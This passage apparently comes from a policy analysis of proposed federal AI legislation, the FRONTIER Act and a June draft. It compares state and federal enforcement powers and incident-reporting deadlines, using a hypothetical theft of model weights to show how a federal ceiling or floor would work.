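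A state attorney general has to opt in before enforcing the FRONTIER Act, under regulations that the Commerce Department writes. Under the Act, the Under Secretary "may" write these regulations and has no deadline. An Under Secretary who didn't want state enforcers could leave the regulations unwritten, and states would have to persuade a court that they could opt in anyway.

Federal lawsuits also take priority. Once the U.S. attorney general sues over a violation, no state can start its own case about it, and any case a state has already started must stop. The state's case resumes only if the federal one ends without a binding decision. A weak federal lawsuit, or one settled on lenient terms, could therefore end a strong state case.

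States would also see less evidence than federal officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers send redacted copies of audits and assessments to attorneys general who have opted in, while federal officials can demand a verifier's full report. A state that thinks a company has redacted too much can ask for a review by the Under Secretary, who must answer within 30 days. More strangely, the June draft bars every government from using information that companies share with CAISI to "regulate an activity" of the company that supplied it. A developer might argue that this covers the incident reports and audits a state would need for its case.

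Neither bill gives the states money for this work, and Agreement States have struggled to keep trained staff without federal funds. The lack of money matters less for enforcing a reporting deadline than for judging a safety framework, because judging one well would require experts that only some states could afford.

### One incident, two deadlines

Suppose the June draft became law on July 1, 2027, and a thief later copied a developer's model weights and used the model in a cyberattack that injured a hospital patient. The developer discovers this at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028. The attack is over and nobody else is in immediate danger, so the 24-hour rules don't apply. The draft gives the developer 15 days to report, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

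| Deadline | With a federal ceiling | With a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, March 9, 9 a.m. | No report is due | New York and Illinois must have reports |
| Tuesday, March 21 | CAISI must have a report | CAISI and California must have reports |

With a ceiling, officials in Illinois might hear nothing for 12 more days. Even then, CAISI would send the report to the state's attorney general rather than its emergency agency, and only if the attorney general had opted in. The draft sets no deadline for CAISI to do so. Meanwhile, the thief could attack other hospitals that the state could have warned.

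With a floor, the developer would have to write an early report for New York and Illinois, probably before it understood what had happened, and a fuller one later. Some details might be wrong, and more officials would hold information that could help another attacker. But these drawbacks are small for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a short first report could leave out the technical details.

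A floor would also help where federal law is stricter. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft, unlike the state laws, doesn't require an incident to have caused actual harm. If the thief had copied the weights but not yet used them, the developer would have to tell CAISI within 15 days but might not have to tell the states.

The FRONTIER Act would remove most of the difference, because its reporting deadline is 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. If the Act set a ceiling on state requirements, New York and Illinois would lose little reporting speed at first, though their agencies would no longer receive reports directly. States then could not later require a first report within 24 hours.

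The sponsors took seven weeks to shorten the deadline from 15 days to the 72 hours that New York and Illinois had already chosen. If Congress had enacted the June draft as a ceiling, the 15-day deadline would have applied in every state for three years, and no state could have shown that a shorter one worked.
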